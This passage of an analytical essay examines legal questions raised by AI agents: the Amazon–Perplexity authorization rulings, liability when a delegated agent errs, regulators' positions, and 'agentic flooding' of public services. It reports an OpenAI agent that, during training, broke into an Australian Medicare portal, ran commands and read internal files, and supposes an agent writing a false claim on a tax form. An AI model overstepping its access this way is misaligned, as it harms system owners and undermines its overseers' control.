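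At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable, according to Eslinger (2026) in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*. On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that the judge had since trimmed the amended lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. Amazon still has to prove those claims.

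### What the August ruling leaves open

The ruling concerns an assistant in the user's own browser, but many agents run elsewhere. The lawyer Wu points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that agents are moving onto their providers' machines. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, uses its own virtual computer. If the homeowner's agent did the same, its requests would reach the shop from the provider's machine. The provider would look much more like the one entering the shop's site, and *Power Ventures* could apply if the shop had objected. It is odd for so much to depend on where the browser runs, since the agent would click the same things and buy the same kettle either way.

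A provider might also be liable for directing someone else's access. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* describes the airline Ryanair's case against Booking Holdings, in which the court held that a company may be liable if it directs, induces or controls someone else's violation of the act. This would help Amazon only if someone else had violated the act, and a customer with a valid account is unlikely to have done so.

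Smith declined to decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. He noted that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms its users accept. The ruling doesn't require Amazon to admit any agent. Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin reports that customers saw a message that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials, while Meta says Muse can't see their passwords.

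IAPP reports that Amazon suspended customers' accounts in the Perplexity dispute before reversing course, and suggests that enforcing terms against users may be the more legally appropriate remedy. That follows from treating the agent's access as the user's own. But the homeowner could then lose her account because of a browser label she didn't choose and probably never saw.

Neither the ruling nor China's rule that developers must consent to agents depends on how fast an agent works or how much it does. On Smith's reasoning, an assistant in the homeowner's browser counts as her access whether it loads five pages a day or 5,760. The US act comes closest to measuring volume with its $5,000 threshold, but that is an amount of money, and Amazon met it with the cost of blocking Comet rather than the cost of serving its requests. Working at a human pace is therefore no defence to a hacking claim.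 Load might matter more in a claim for trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone's property, which Wu lists among the remedies still available to platforms. These laws would do little to help the county with 200,000 appeals, since each homeowner is entitled to file one.

### Wu's presumption of authorization

Wu wants courts to ask whom an agent is acting for rather than which machine sends the request. If the agent is following its user's directions, courts would presume that the user's authorization extends to the provider, even if the agent runs on the provider's servers. The platform could rebut that presumption by showing that a particular instance of access served the provider's own purposes.

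Wu first draws on agency law, which lets an account holder send someone else to act for her, with rights limited to the task. He then relies on *Van Buren*, in which a police sergeant who was entitled to search a licence plate database broke his department's policy by running a search for money. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access, because the policy restricted the purpose of his search rather than his access to the database. Wu argues that Amazon's objection to Comet likewise restricts how a customer enters rather than whether she may enter. He adds that a criminal law should give fair notice, which is difficult if guilt depends on where software runs.

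The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly about California's statute in *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018). Rimini, a support company, used automated tools to download Oracle's materials for customers who were entitled to them. Oracle's terms prohibited the method, but the court held that breaking those terms didn't by itself violate the statute.

*Van Buren* gives Wu less support than *Rimini* does, since the Supreme Court left open whether limits in contracts or policies can count as barriers to entry. *Power Ventures* is also difficult for his argument. He could treat Power as a provider serving its own ends because it sent its messages to promote itself, but the 2016 court didn't base its decision on that.

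Wu's exception resembles an old rule that employers are liable for what a servant does on an errand, but not for a detour the servant takes for his own purposes. An agent that reads kettle prices for the homeowner is acting within her authorization. If its provider also used her login to collect prices for a database it sells, the provider would lose the benefit of that authorization. Wu thinks Comet acts within its users' authorization, because Chesney found that it sent data to Perplexity to carry out their requests. He says the alleged disguise doesn't change this, since Amazon's block targeted the software and the user's password remained valid. That may be right about hacking law, but it means a provider could disguise its agent without losing the presumption.

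The main difficulty is that the platform never sees the instruction that defines the errand. Wu acknowledges this but says the platform can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain the rest through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence. But the requests may look identical in both cases. An agent that opens 40 kettle pages for the homeowner sends the shop the same requests whether its provider then deletes the prices or keeps them to sell.

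A class action against Perplexity suggests how hard it would be for a shop to detect such conduct. According to Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*, users allege that Comet sends Perplexity the full address of every page they visit, even if they have switched off access to their browsing history and never opened the assistant. The users haven't proved this, but if they are right, the data travels from their computers to Perplexity, and Amazon's logs wouldn't show it.

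A provider could instead receive the presumption only if it kept a record of what the user asked for and what it did with the data, and produced that record when a platform raised a credible doubt. A platform's objection alone would still not make a shopping tool count as a hacking tool, but the platform would no longer have to prove something that only the provider knows.

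## Who answers for what a delegated agent does?

In the Comet case, the Ninth Circuit decided who had entered Amazon's site. An agent that enters a site lawfully can still carry out its task badly, and then someone has to bear the loss.

Suppose the homeowner switches off approvals and asks her agent to buy a kettle for up to $50 and to appeal her property tax. The agent spends $48 on a stovetop kettle that doesn't work on her induction hob, from a shop that doesn't take returns. It also states on the appeal form that her basement is unfinished, because it relied on an old property listing. She finished the basement two years ago, but she hasn't read the form. The county lowers its valuation by $40,000, which saves her $480 a year.

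### The accountability objection

A human assistant would have had his own reasons to be careful, because he could lose his job, owe his employer for the kettle or face prosecution for lying on the form. He could also explain afterwards what he had done. Nobody can sue an AI agent, because it has no money or legal standing, and nobody can imprison or shame it. The homeowner has money and a reputation, but she may not know what the agent did.

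The objection is that penalties make people careful when they would be penalized for their own decisions. Here the agent decided to describe the basement as unfinished, but the homeowner would suffer any penalty, so punishing her might not make the next form more accurate. The objection is sometimes put as the claim that nobody is responsible, which is too strong, since the county can easily find the homeowner.

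The law often makes one party answer for another, as employers do for their staff. The objection therefore doesn't rule out delegation to software, but someone has to decide which party should pay.

### The candidates

The user is the obvious person to hold responsible, because she chose to use an agent, switched off its approvals and keeps the $480. But she can't inspect the model and had no particular reason to expect this mistake.

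The operator here is also the homeowner. If her employer had supplied the agent and switched off approvals for all its staff, the employer's choice would have let a false form go out unread, and she could fairly argue that the employer should share the cost.

The provider is best able to correct the fault for every user, which is a good reason to make it pay. But consumer software terms usually limit what the provider owes, and US courts generally don't let buyers of a defective product sue in tort for purely financial losses. The EU's new product liability directive covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, but people can claim under it only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a kettle that won't heat on one kind of hob.

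The receiving service has the weakest connection to the mistake. The shop delivered what the agent ordered, and would be at fault only if its page had misdescribed the kettle or hidden the returns policy. In the UK, a consumer can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days for any reason, so the shop would have to take the kettle back. US law has no general equivalent. The county could have compared the form with its own building permits, but it isn't responsible for a false statement just because it failed to catch it.

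### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law is fairly clear about responsibility between the homeowner and the shop. An agent has *actual authority* to do what he reasonably believes the principal wants, given what she has said and done. Under *apparent authority*, he can bind her beyond that, but only if her own conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe he had authority.

The $48 kettle is within the price she set, but she never said what kind she wanted. A human assistant who had seen her kitchen would know that the kettle had to work on an induction hob. A court could ask what a reasonable assistant would have understood, though that is an odd test for software that may never have had this information.

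If the agent had bought a $180 coffee machine, it would clearly have exceeded its actual authority. The shop could still rely on apparent authority, because the homeowner gave the agent her password and card. That doctrine doesn't fit well if the shop thought it was dealing with the homeowner herself, but a court would probably hold her to the purchase anyway.

A human assistant who exceeds his authority generally owes his principal for the loss. If he had no authority of either kind, the shop can claim against him for implying that he did. When the agent is software, neither claim is available, and agency law doesn't automatically allow them to be brought against the provider instead.

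The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, avoids some of this difficulty by treating a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. On that view, the program isn't legally an agent, and its user answers for it even if it malfunctions in a way nobody expected. This favors the shop but does little to help the homeowner recover her money from the provider.

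### Contracts made by software

Legislators dealt with automated contracts long before language models. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions or the terms. So the homeowner can't escape the purchase merely because she never saw the order. The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) also recognises such contracts, but only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Agency law only partly settles whether a purchase beyond the agent's instructions is attributable to that person.

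Under the uniform act, an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's program can also sometimes undo the transaction if the program gave her no chance to correct the error. This rule suits someone who types 100 instead of 10 at a checkout with no confirmation page. It fits the homeowner's case less well, because her own agent chose the kettle and probably clicked through a confirmation page.

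It's also difficult to say what an automated buyer or seller knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that a program had made at about 250 times the market price after a fault at a currency exchange. The exchange argued that the trades rested on a mistake. To decide whether the program's owner had known of the mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. That works reasonably well for a program with fixed rules, but it is harder to apply to the homeowner's agent, because she wrote no rules for choosing a kettle and the engineers who trained the model know nothing about her hob.

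### The card payment

Card protections apply most clearly when a stranger steals the card. US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. If apparent authority binds her to the coffee machine purchase, the $50 limit probably won't help her. She also can't easily dispute the charge as a delivery error, because the shop sent what her agent ordered.

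The rules for debit cards are less favourable to someone who shares her card. If a consumer gives another person her card or code, the rules generally don't protect her from payments that person makes until she tells the bank that the person may no longer use it. The rules refer to a person, so it's unclear how they apply to software.

UK law has a similar gap. As Payment Expert (2026) explains, a payment requires the customer's explicit consent under the Payment Services Regulations 2017. The rules on standing payment authorities, which let a customer agree to payments in advance, only partly cover an agent that makes its own choices. A direct debit to an electricity company has a known recipient and purpose, but an instruction to "lower my bills" has neither. Freshfields (2026) adds that none of the current rules explicitly provides for authentication that a human didn't start.

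Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* describes a Treasury consultation on payment services that asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised transactions need to change for agents. The consultation ran from 14 July to 6 October 2026, according to Buckingham Capital Consulting. American Express had already launched a system in April 2026 with the first purchase protection for agents from a card scheme, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. This could be a sensible way to handle small losses, but customers of other schemes can't rely on it.

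### The false statement

Correcting the homeowner's tax is relatively easy. The county can normally restore the right valuation, and in many places it can collect what she underpaid even if she didn't know about the mistake.

Punishing someone is harder, because perjury and fraud generally require a person who knew that the statement was false. The homeowner knew about her basement but didn't know about the form, and the provider didn't know about either. The agent invented the claim on the form, but it can't commit a crime. A human assistant who did the same could have been prosecuted.

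This gives the homeowner a reason not to read the form. She knowingly makes a false statement if she reads it and submits it anyway, but probably not if she submits it unread. Courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge, which would cover someone who suspected her agent of lying and decided not to check. They would have more trouble applying this to someone who trusted an agent that had usually been right.

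### Care and activity

Who pays for harm also affects how often agents act. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained why in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980).

Someone who causes harm pays for it under *negligence* only if she took too little care, and under *strict liability* however careful she was. Either rule gives her a reason to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. But precautions rarely remove all the risk, and under negligence a careful person doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so she has no reason to count it when deciding how often to act. Under strict liability she pays for that harm too, so she stops when acting again is no longer worth the total cost, including the harm.

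In principle, a court could find someone negligent for acting too often, but it would need to know how much each repetition was worth to that person. This is much harder to establish than whether the person took a particular precaution. Shavell pointed out that courts therefore usually assess how much care people took and not how often they acted.

Suppose the homeowner's agent tries to lower her repair bills by asking plumbers to visit and give quotes. Without a check of the address and time, 4% of requests send a plumber on a wasted trip that costs him $50, so the expected harm is $2 per request. A check costs 50 cents and cuts the chance of a wasted trip to 1%, which lowers the expected harm to 50 cents. The first request of the year is worth $2.98 to the homeowner, and each further request is worth two cents less than the one before. To keep the example simple, assume her savings are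 a real gain rather than money the plumbers lose.

If she faces no liability, she skips the check and sends requests until another one is worth nothing to her. Under negligence, she pays 50 cents per request for the check but nothing for the remaining harm, so she stops when another request is worth less than 50 cents to her. Under strict liability, she also pays for the expected harm, which adds 50 cents per request, so she stops when another request is worth less than a dollar.

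| Rule | Check made? | Requests a year | Expected harm to plumbers | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No | 150 | $300 | −$76.50 |
| Negligence | Yes | 125 | $62.50 | $92.50 |
| Strict liability | Yes | 100 | $50 | $99 |

Most of the improvement comes from the check, which both liability rules encourage. Strict liability adds only $6.50 per household. Across 200,000 households, though, a negligence rule leads to 5 million more requests a year and 50,000 more wasted trips than strict liability does. Under the negligence rule, nobody owes the plumbers anything for those trips, because each agent has taken proper care.

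An agent makes this gap matter more because it removes the effort of repeating a request. If each request took the homeowner ten minutes and her time was worth $20 an hour, it would cost her over $3. Even the first request is worth less than that, so she would send none under either rule. Negligence law has been able to ignore how often people repeat many small acts, partly because repeating them is tedious.

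So there is a good argument for strict liability for acts that agents can repeat with little effort, but the cost has to reach whoever decides how many requests to send. If the provider pays for each wasted trip and charges customers a flat monthly fee, the homeowner still has no reason to send fewer requests. The provider would have to charge per request or limit how many each customer can send.

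Strict liability also has a drawback that Shavell recognised. If plumbers receive full compensation for wasted trips, they have less reason to cut back on speculative visits. The rule also has no effect unless someone brings a claim. Few plumbers would sue over $50, and those who did would have to show which agent had sent them to the wrong address.

### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by letting them run businesses, leased a shop in San Francisco in 2026 and gave it to an agent called Luna to manage. According to the company, Luna chose what to sell and hired staff, but Andon Labs was their formal employer.

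This gave the agent far more autonomy than the homeowner's agent has, but the legal position was simpler. A landlord owed rent or an employee owed wages would know which company to sue, because Andon Labs had chosen the agent, set up the business and put its own name on the commitments. So an agent can have a lot of autonomy and it can still be clear who is responsible, at least when one company accepts responsibility in advance. It's less clear that this would work for millions of households that use somebody else's agent and sign nothing for each errand.

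### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government website in 2026. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. Because the agent was not acting for a user, OpenAI was effectively its provider, operator and user, and there should have been little doubt about who had to answer for it.

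Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents released to the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, the agent failed to obtain non-public data from one government body and turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It then read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

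OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 29 days later, on 10 September. Its email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

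Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, criticised OpenAI for the delay. He also said the investigation would examine why government systems hadn't detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Both criticisms seem fair. Having an identifiable company behind an agent doesn't help much until someone notices what the agent did.

The homeowner has only one agent's record to read, so in some ways her task is easier than OpenAI's. But she has no security team, and if a false form lowers her tax bill, she has little reason to look for the error and may never discover it.

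### What regulators require

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services in the UK, published *Our approach to Agentic AI* on 24 November 2026. The guidance is for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether the firm builds an AI system or buys it, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. The FCA expects the firm to understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and how to control them in real time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks. The FCA can prosecute, ban individuals from regulated work and fine firms that break its rules.

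Firms must also prepare for customers who send their own agents. The Paypers says a firm should work out how to tell that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. The FCA asks firms to consider whether they should accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. This advice is useful to the homeowner's bank, but it doesn't settle whether the bank or the homeowner pays for a mistaken order.

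A provider can't avoid these rules by calling itself a technology company. The provider may need the FCA's authorisation if its agent arranges credit, gives financial advice or provides payment services. Meta has kept some of these functions out of the UK version of Muse. Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026) reports that Muse can renew car insurance, chase refunds and buy things in the UK, but can't read users' bank statements. The FCA also told consumers to check what protections, if any, they have when an agent goes wrong.

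Consumer law applies beyond finance. In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition and consumer regulator, published guidance advising businesses that consumer protection rules cover their AI agents in the same way as their human staff. Businesses that break these rules risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, according to *CMA Focus On Agentic AI And Impact On Consumers* (Black, 2026). So if the shop's agent misled the homeowner about the kettle, the shop would have to answer for it. The guidance helps her much less if her own agent misreads an accurate page.

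LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant* reports that the CMA also persuaded Meta to change its consumer terms before Muse's UK launch. Many disputes between a homeowner and her provider would depend on those terms. Under a voluntary arrangement with the UK's data protection regulator, Meta will report on Muse as it develops. Malcolm (2026) writes in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers reminded to meet their data* that the regulator will publish guidance on agents in spring 2027.

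A provider's responsibilities can change when it updates its agent. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that first explains household spending and later helps its user apply for credit. The provider may then need authorisation that it didn't need before. The CMA, the FCA and two other regulators expect firms to assess such changes against the rules, as they told ministers in a letter of 16 November.

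### Does existing law suffice?

One reply to the accountability objection is that every agent has a person or company behind it, so the law needs no special rules for software. UK regulators largely take this view. The FCA doesn't plan extra regulations for AI. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs in October 2026 that it would first make full use of its existing powers, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from four UK regulators, warns that "my agent did it" won't be a defence, according to a Digital Watch summary also titled *The future of agentic AI*. The paper states that it doesn't represent policy, but the principle is consistent with what the regulators have done since.

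The reply is convincing for a bank that uses an agent to serve its customers, because the bank chose the system, can monitor it and answers to a regulator. It's less convincing for the homeowner, whose agent may involve separate companies that trained the model, built the product and supplied a tool. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports the regulators' concern that responsibility is harder to establish when several agents are involved. If a second agent supplied the old property listing, each company may reasonably argue that another caused the mistake.

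People in the financial system also doubt that the existing rules are enough. UK Finance (2025), the banking industry's trade body, calls liability a key area of uncertainty. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (reported by Pinsent Masons). She also thinks it is unrealistic to rely on a human to oversee everything an agent does.

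The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that only 40% of consumers know they have no recourse after acting on financial advice from a general-purpose AI tool. People who wrongly expect compensation will probably supervise their agents less than they should.

A reasonable rule would make the user answer first to the shop or county, since they can't see how her agent works or which companies supplied its parts. She could then recover her loss from the provider if the agent had gone beyond her recorded instructions. Zhang and Xu's certification scheme similarly requires a provider to accept responsibility when its agent exceeds its authority. The homeowner would have a good claim over a $180 coffee machine, but a weaker one over a $48 kettle because she had described it badly.

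The provider would need to keep a record of her instructions, and would pass the cost of claims on to customers. But a provider whose agents overspent on one order in 20 would have to charge much more than one whose agents overspent on one in 1,000, which would give it a strong reason to fix its agents.

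## What happens when millions of agents each act at a human pace?

Better agents would make fewer mistakes, but someone at the county would still have to read the error-free appeals. Liability rules do little to limit a large number of honest appeals, because filing them isn't wrongful and gives nobody grounds to sue.

### Effort as a hidden limit

Many public services can cope only because most people who could use them don't bother. To appeal a property tax assessment, for example, a homeowner has to read the rules, find comparable sales and fill in a form, and many with a good case decide it isn't worth the time. That effort acts as an unwritten limit on appeals, and the county hires only enough staff for the people who file, a much smaller group than those who could.

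Suppose an appeal would save the homeowner $480 in the first year but take her ten hours, and she values her time at $20 an hour. The appeal costs her $200, so it is worth filing only if she has at least a 42% chance of winning. If an agent does the work for $1, the appeal is worth filing at any chance above about 0.2%. The agent may cost even less than that, since a columnist in Computer Weekly puts the cost of having one appeal his council tax band, the British equivalent, at about 12p.

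The effort of appealing discourages people with weak cases, but it also stops a neighbour with a smaller house who would certainly win and save only $100.

A hypothetical county of 100,000 households receives 1,000 appeals a year if 1% of households appeal by hand. If agents remove the effort and 20% appeal, it receives 20,000. At two hours of staff time per appeal and 1,600 working hours per employee each year, the work grows from just over one full-time job to 25. An office that can handle 1,250 appeals a year would need 16 years to process the 20,000.

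Each household in this example files at most one appeal, so a limit of one per household wouldn't prevent any of the 20,000 appeals. Making each agent fill in the form at human speed would delay its appeal by only a few minutes.

The 20% figure is invented, and real increases could be much smaller. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) cites a Boston app for requesting city services that led to 33% more reports. But the app saved people much less effort than an agent could, because they still had to notice problems such as broken streetlights and decide to report them.

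### The flooding study

Schmitz and colleagues use the term *agentic flooding* for cases where AI agents substantially strain a government service by causing a surge in the number or complexity of requests it receives. They count ordinary chatbots that can search the web as agents, so the definition covers a letter of complaint that ChatGPT writes and a person sends.

A language model searched for examples in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as benefits, tax and freedom of information, and suggested 2,288 services. A service qualified only if AI could plausibly make requests to it easier, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source had linked the change to AI. After human review, 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions remained. Officials had linked the change to AI in 58 of them.

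Requests had become longer or more complex in 90% of the cases, more numerous in 60%, and both in half. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. In 87% of cases, people had used a language model to write text, which they generally submitted by hand.

Schmitz and colleagues found no sign of agents navigating government websites on their own. This is weak evidence that agents aren't doing so. Although officials can often recognise a chatbot's prose, a form with short boxes looks much the same whether a person or an agent fills it in.

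Governments had explicitly responded in 56% of the cases, often with mild measures such as guidance on using AI. The more substantial responses fall into three groups, and a case can belong to more than one.

| Response | Share of the 84 cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting AI tools | 25% (21 cases) | Brazil used AI to help detect fake medical certificates |
| Adding friction | 17% (14 cases) | Japan blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation |
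| Redesigning the service | 15% (13 cases) | South Korea introduced a way to check that case numbers are real |

Friction includes fees, identity checks and limits per claimant, which Schmitz and colleagues didn't count separately. They also didn't measure whether the responses worked. They think the strain so far has been moderate and that governments can probably prevent most services from collapsing.

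### Testing whether AI caused the rise

The dataset is better evidence that people blame AI for these surges than that AI caused them. A case could enter the dataset only if someone had blamed AI, and officials read the same news about AI, so the agreement between cases isn't very informative. This weakens Schmitz and colleagues' argument that any other explanation would need many sources to have made the same mistake independently. They acknowledge that their method can't establish cause or show how common flooding is. Only 25 cases have figures for volume over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in 2022.

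AI is more likely to have caused a rise in demand if the rise came after the tools became available, was larger where they help most, and can't be explained by a change in the rules. Some German social courts attribute most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. The rise did come after the tools became available, and the courts can judge from the claims themselves. But the courts would also have received more cases if benefit offices had refused more applications that year.

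Dutch objections to property valuations are the closest real parallel to the homeowner's appeal. Schmitz and colleagues count them among the more severe cases. The government responded by stopping intermediary firms from collecting fees on certain types of request. If these firms caused much of the increase in objections, some of it might have happened without AI.

The cause is even less certain in a case from California. In 2025, the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area was considering fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters when it received more than 20,000 comments opposing them, compared with the usual handful. The board rejected the fees, and a consultant took credit for the campaign, which used the platform CiviClick.

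CiviClick advertises itself as "AI-powered". It denies using AI in this campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026), and its chief executive said he couldn't share how the comments were generated. The flood of comments certainly happened, but AI's part in it is disputed. At least three people also said they hadn't submitted the comments that carried their names. That would be impersonation, which is a different problem from a homeowner authorising an agent to file her appeal.

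RadicalxChange's *Building the canals before the flood* describes a campaign to save a go-kart track whose lease was under threat. The track's operator appealed on social media, and supporters sent 3,682 submissions, totalling 345,000 words, with the help of AI. The operator said council staff would need 45 days to read them. At 240 words a minute, one person could read them all in 24 hours, so the operator was either exaggerating or including a lot of other work. The submissions averaged 94 words, which most people could write without help, so the appeal on social media may well have mattered more than the AI.

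Other warnings are predictions. *When AI floods government services* (2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, says requests "could rise sharply". The columnist's 12p appeal is also an example of what an agent could do, and the county with 20,000 appeals is hypothetical. The best reason to take these predictions seriously is that people have an incentive to file once filing costs them almost nothing.

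### When more requests are a gain

A rise in requests isn't always bad, even if it strains a service. In *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems*, mySociety, a British charity that runs websites for dealing with public bodies, sorts requests by who benefits.

A claim for state support has a *private benefit*, meaning that it helps almost nobody except the claimant. If she is entitled to the money, her claim is a gain even if it makes the queue longer. But a government may not have budgeted for everyone to claim. Schmitz and colleagues note that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many people claimed in the past.

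Some requests have a *collective benefit*. When one person reports a pothole, everyone who uses the road benefits from the repair. mySociety's site WhatDoTheyKnow publishes freedom of information requests and the answers, so others who want the same information needn't ask again. Agents could benefit from such a site too, but only if they search it before filing, even when sending a new request is easier.

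In a *zero-sum* interaction, one person's success is another's failure. If a developer and the neighbours opposing him all use agents to write more and longer submissions, the planners have more to read and neither side gains an advantage. mySociety warns that the number of submissions will also become a worse guide to how strongly people feel. That is a good reason to be wary of decisions like the one in Los Angeles.

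Property-tax appeals can be zero-sum too. Many US local governments decide how much money they need and then set a tax rate that will raise it. If some valuations fall, the rate goes up for everyone. Suppose each of the 100,000 houses has a valuation of $300,000 and the county needs $360 million.

| Households that win a $40,000 reduction | Tax rate | Each winner pays | Every other household pays |
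|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20% | – | $3,600 |
| 20,000 | 1.23% | $3,205 | $3,699 |
| All 100,000 | 1.38% | $3,600 | – |

With 20,000 successful appeals, each winner saves $395 and every other household pays $99 more. If all 100,000 households appeal and win, nobody saves anything, but the county still has to read every appeal.

The transfer is fair if the 20,000 houses were overvalued, because their owners had been paying part of their neighbours' share until the appeals corrected this. If the valuations were right and the agents simply argued well, households without agents are now paying part of the share owed by those who appealed.

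### Adding capacity or adding limits

A homeowner who has overpaid for years because she couldn't face the form has a legitimate claim. It would be odd to treat her appeal as a problem because the county had relied on her never making it. Measures to discourage such appeals would also fall hardest on people with the least money and time. Schmitz and colleagues warn that friction disproportionately deters people who are poorer or less comfortable with computers. A $50 fee, for example, would hardly matter to someone who expects to save $2,000, but it would take half the savings of a neighbour who expects to save $100.

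This is a strong argument for adding capacity, although admitting every appeal wouldn't treat everyone equally either. The most capable agents cost money, so wealthier households may use them first. In the tax example, the other households would then each pay $99 more.

Adding capacity may be cheaper than it sounds. If an hour of staff time costs $50, reading the additional 19,000 appeals would cost $1.9 million a year, or $19 per household. But the county can't recruit and train 24 more people in the few weeks before a deadline. It could use AI to sort appeals and draft replies, although laws often restrict automated government decisions. Schmitz and colleagues expect many governments to turn to friction because they can introduce it quickly, while redesigning a service can take years.

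If 300 appeals show that the county has overvalued every house on one estate, it could also revalue the whole estate so that the other owners don't have to appeal. mySociety prefers this kind of collective fix. A short form with boxes for comparable sales would make appeals quicker to read, but it might also encourage more people to file.

Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity checks, partly so that services can enforce limits on each claimant. The checks would stop somebody from filing 500 appeals in other people's names, but they wouldn't help much with 20,000 real homeowners who each file one.

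If the county still couldn't cope, it would need a yearly limit on the number of appeals it reads and a fair way to decide which to read first. Taking them in order of arrival would favour people with agents. mySociety points to two alternatives. The UK's information regulator prioritises complaints about freedom of information by their benefit to the public, and the British Academy, which funds research, chooses partly at random among applications that score above a cutoff. A county could draw lots to set the order of appeals without denying anyone a hearing, although some people would wait a long time.

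### California's SB 1159

California's SB 1159 writes a version of human-like limits into law. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sheppard's *California Government Access Law Amendments* (2026). LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records no votes against the bill at any stage.

The law specifies that an AI system isn't a "person" under seven state laws, including those on public records, open meetings and environmental review. Senator Christopher Cabaldon, who wrote the law, told the Los Angeles Times that AI is therefore "not entitled to three minutes at the school board meeting". People may still use agents for their own dealings with government, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person" (GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026)).

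That condition came from an amendment meant to protect uses such as helping a disabled person take part, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). The committee also noted that no government agency was treating AI as a person, so the bill's effect was unclear.

The law sets no numerical threshold for "ordinary participation". Asking all 58 California counties for the same record is normal for a journalist but unusual for most people. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill partly because officials would have to judge without clear criteria whether AI was involved, and might have to question people to find out.

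UK guidance on vexatious freedom of information requests avoids this difficulty by considering a request's burden, motive and value rather than how it was produced, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*.

SB 1159 also prohibits anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person dealt with a government agency. This could help against forged comments. But if CiviClick is telling the truth about the Los Angeles campaign, the ban wouldn't have applied to the comments that helped prompt the law.

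The condition on volume wouldn't help the county with its tax appeals. None of the seven laws governs those appeals, and filing one a year would be ordinary participation anyway.

### When agents make the same choice

Agents can also cause trouble by acting alike. Suppose the county accepts appeals for 30 days. If 20,000 households choose their filing days independently at random, about 667 appeals arrive each day, and a day with more than 750 would be rare. If their agents all run on one model that files as soon as possible, all 20,000 appeals could arrive on the first day, which might crash the county's website.

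Mistakes can bunch together in the same way. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of misreading a rule about basements. With 20,000 agents, the county should expect 200 wrong forms on average, whether or not the agents tend to make the mistake together. But the spread around that average depends heavily on how closely their mistakes are related. If *n* is the number of agents, *p* is each agent's chance of the mistake and ρ is the correlation between any two agents, the variance in the number of wrong forms is:

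n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

The square root of this is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the number typically strays from the average.

| Correlation between agents | Average number of wrong forms | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 629 |
| 1 | 200 | 1,990 |

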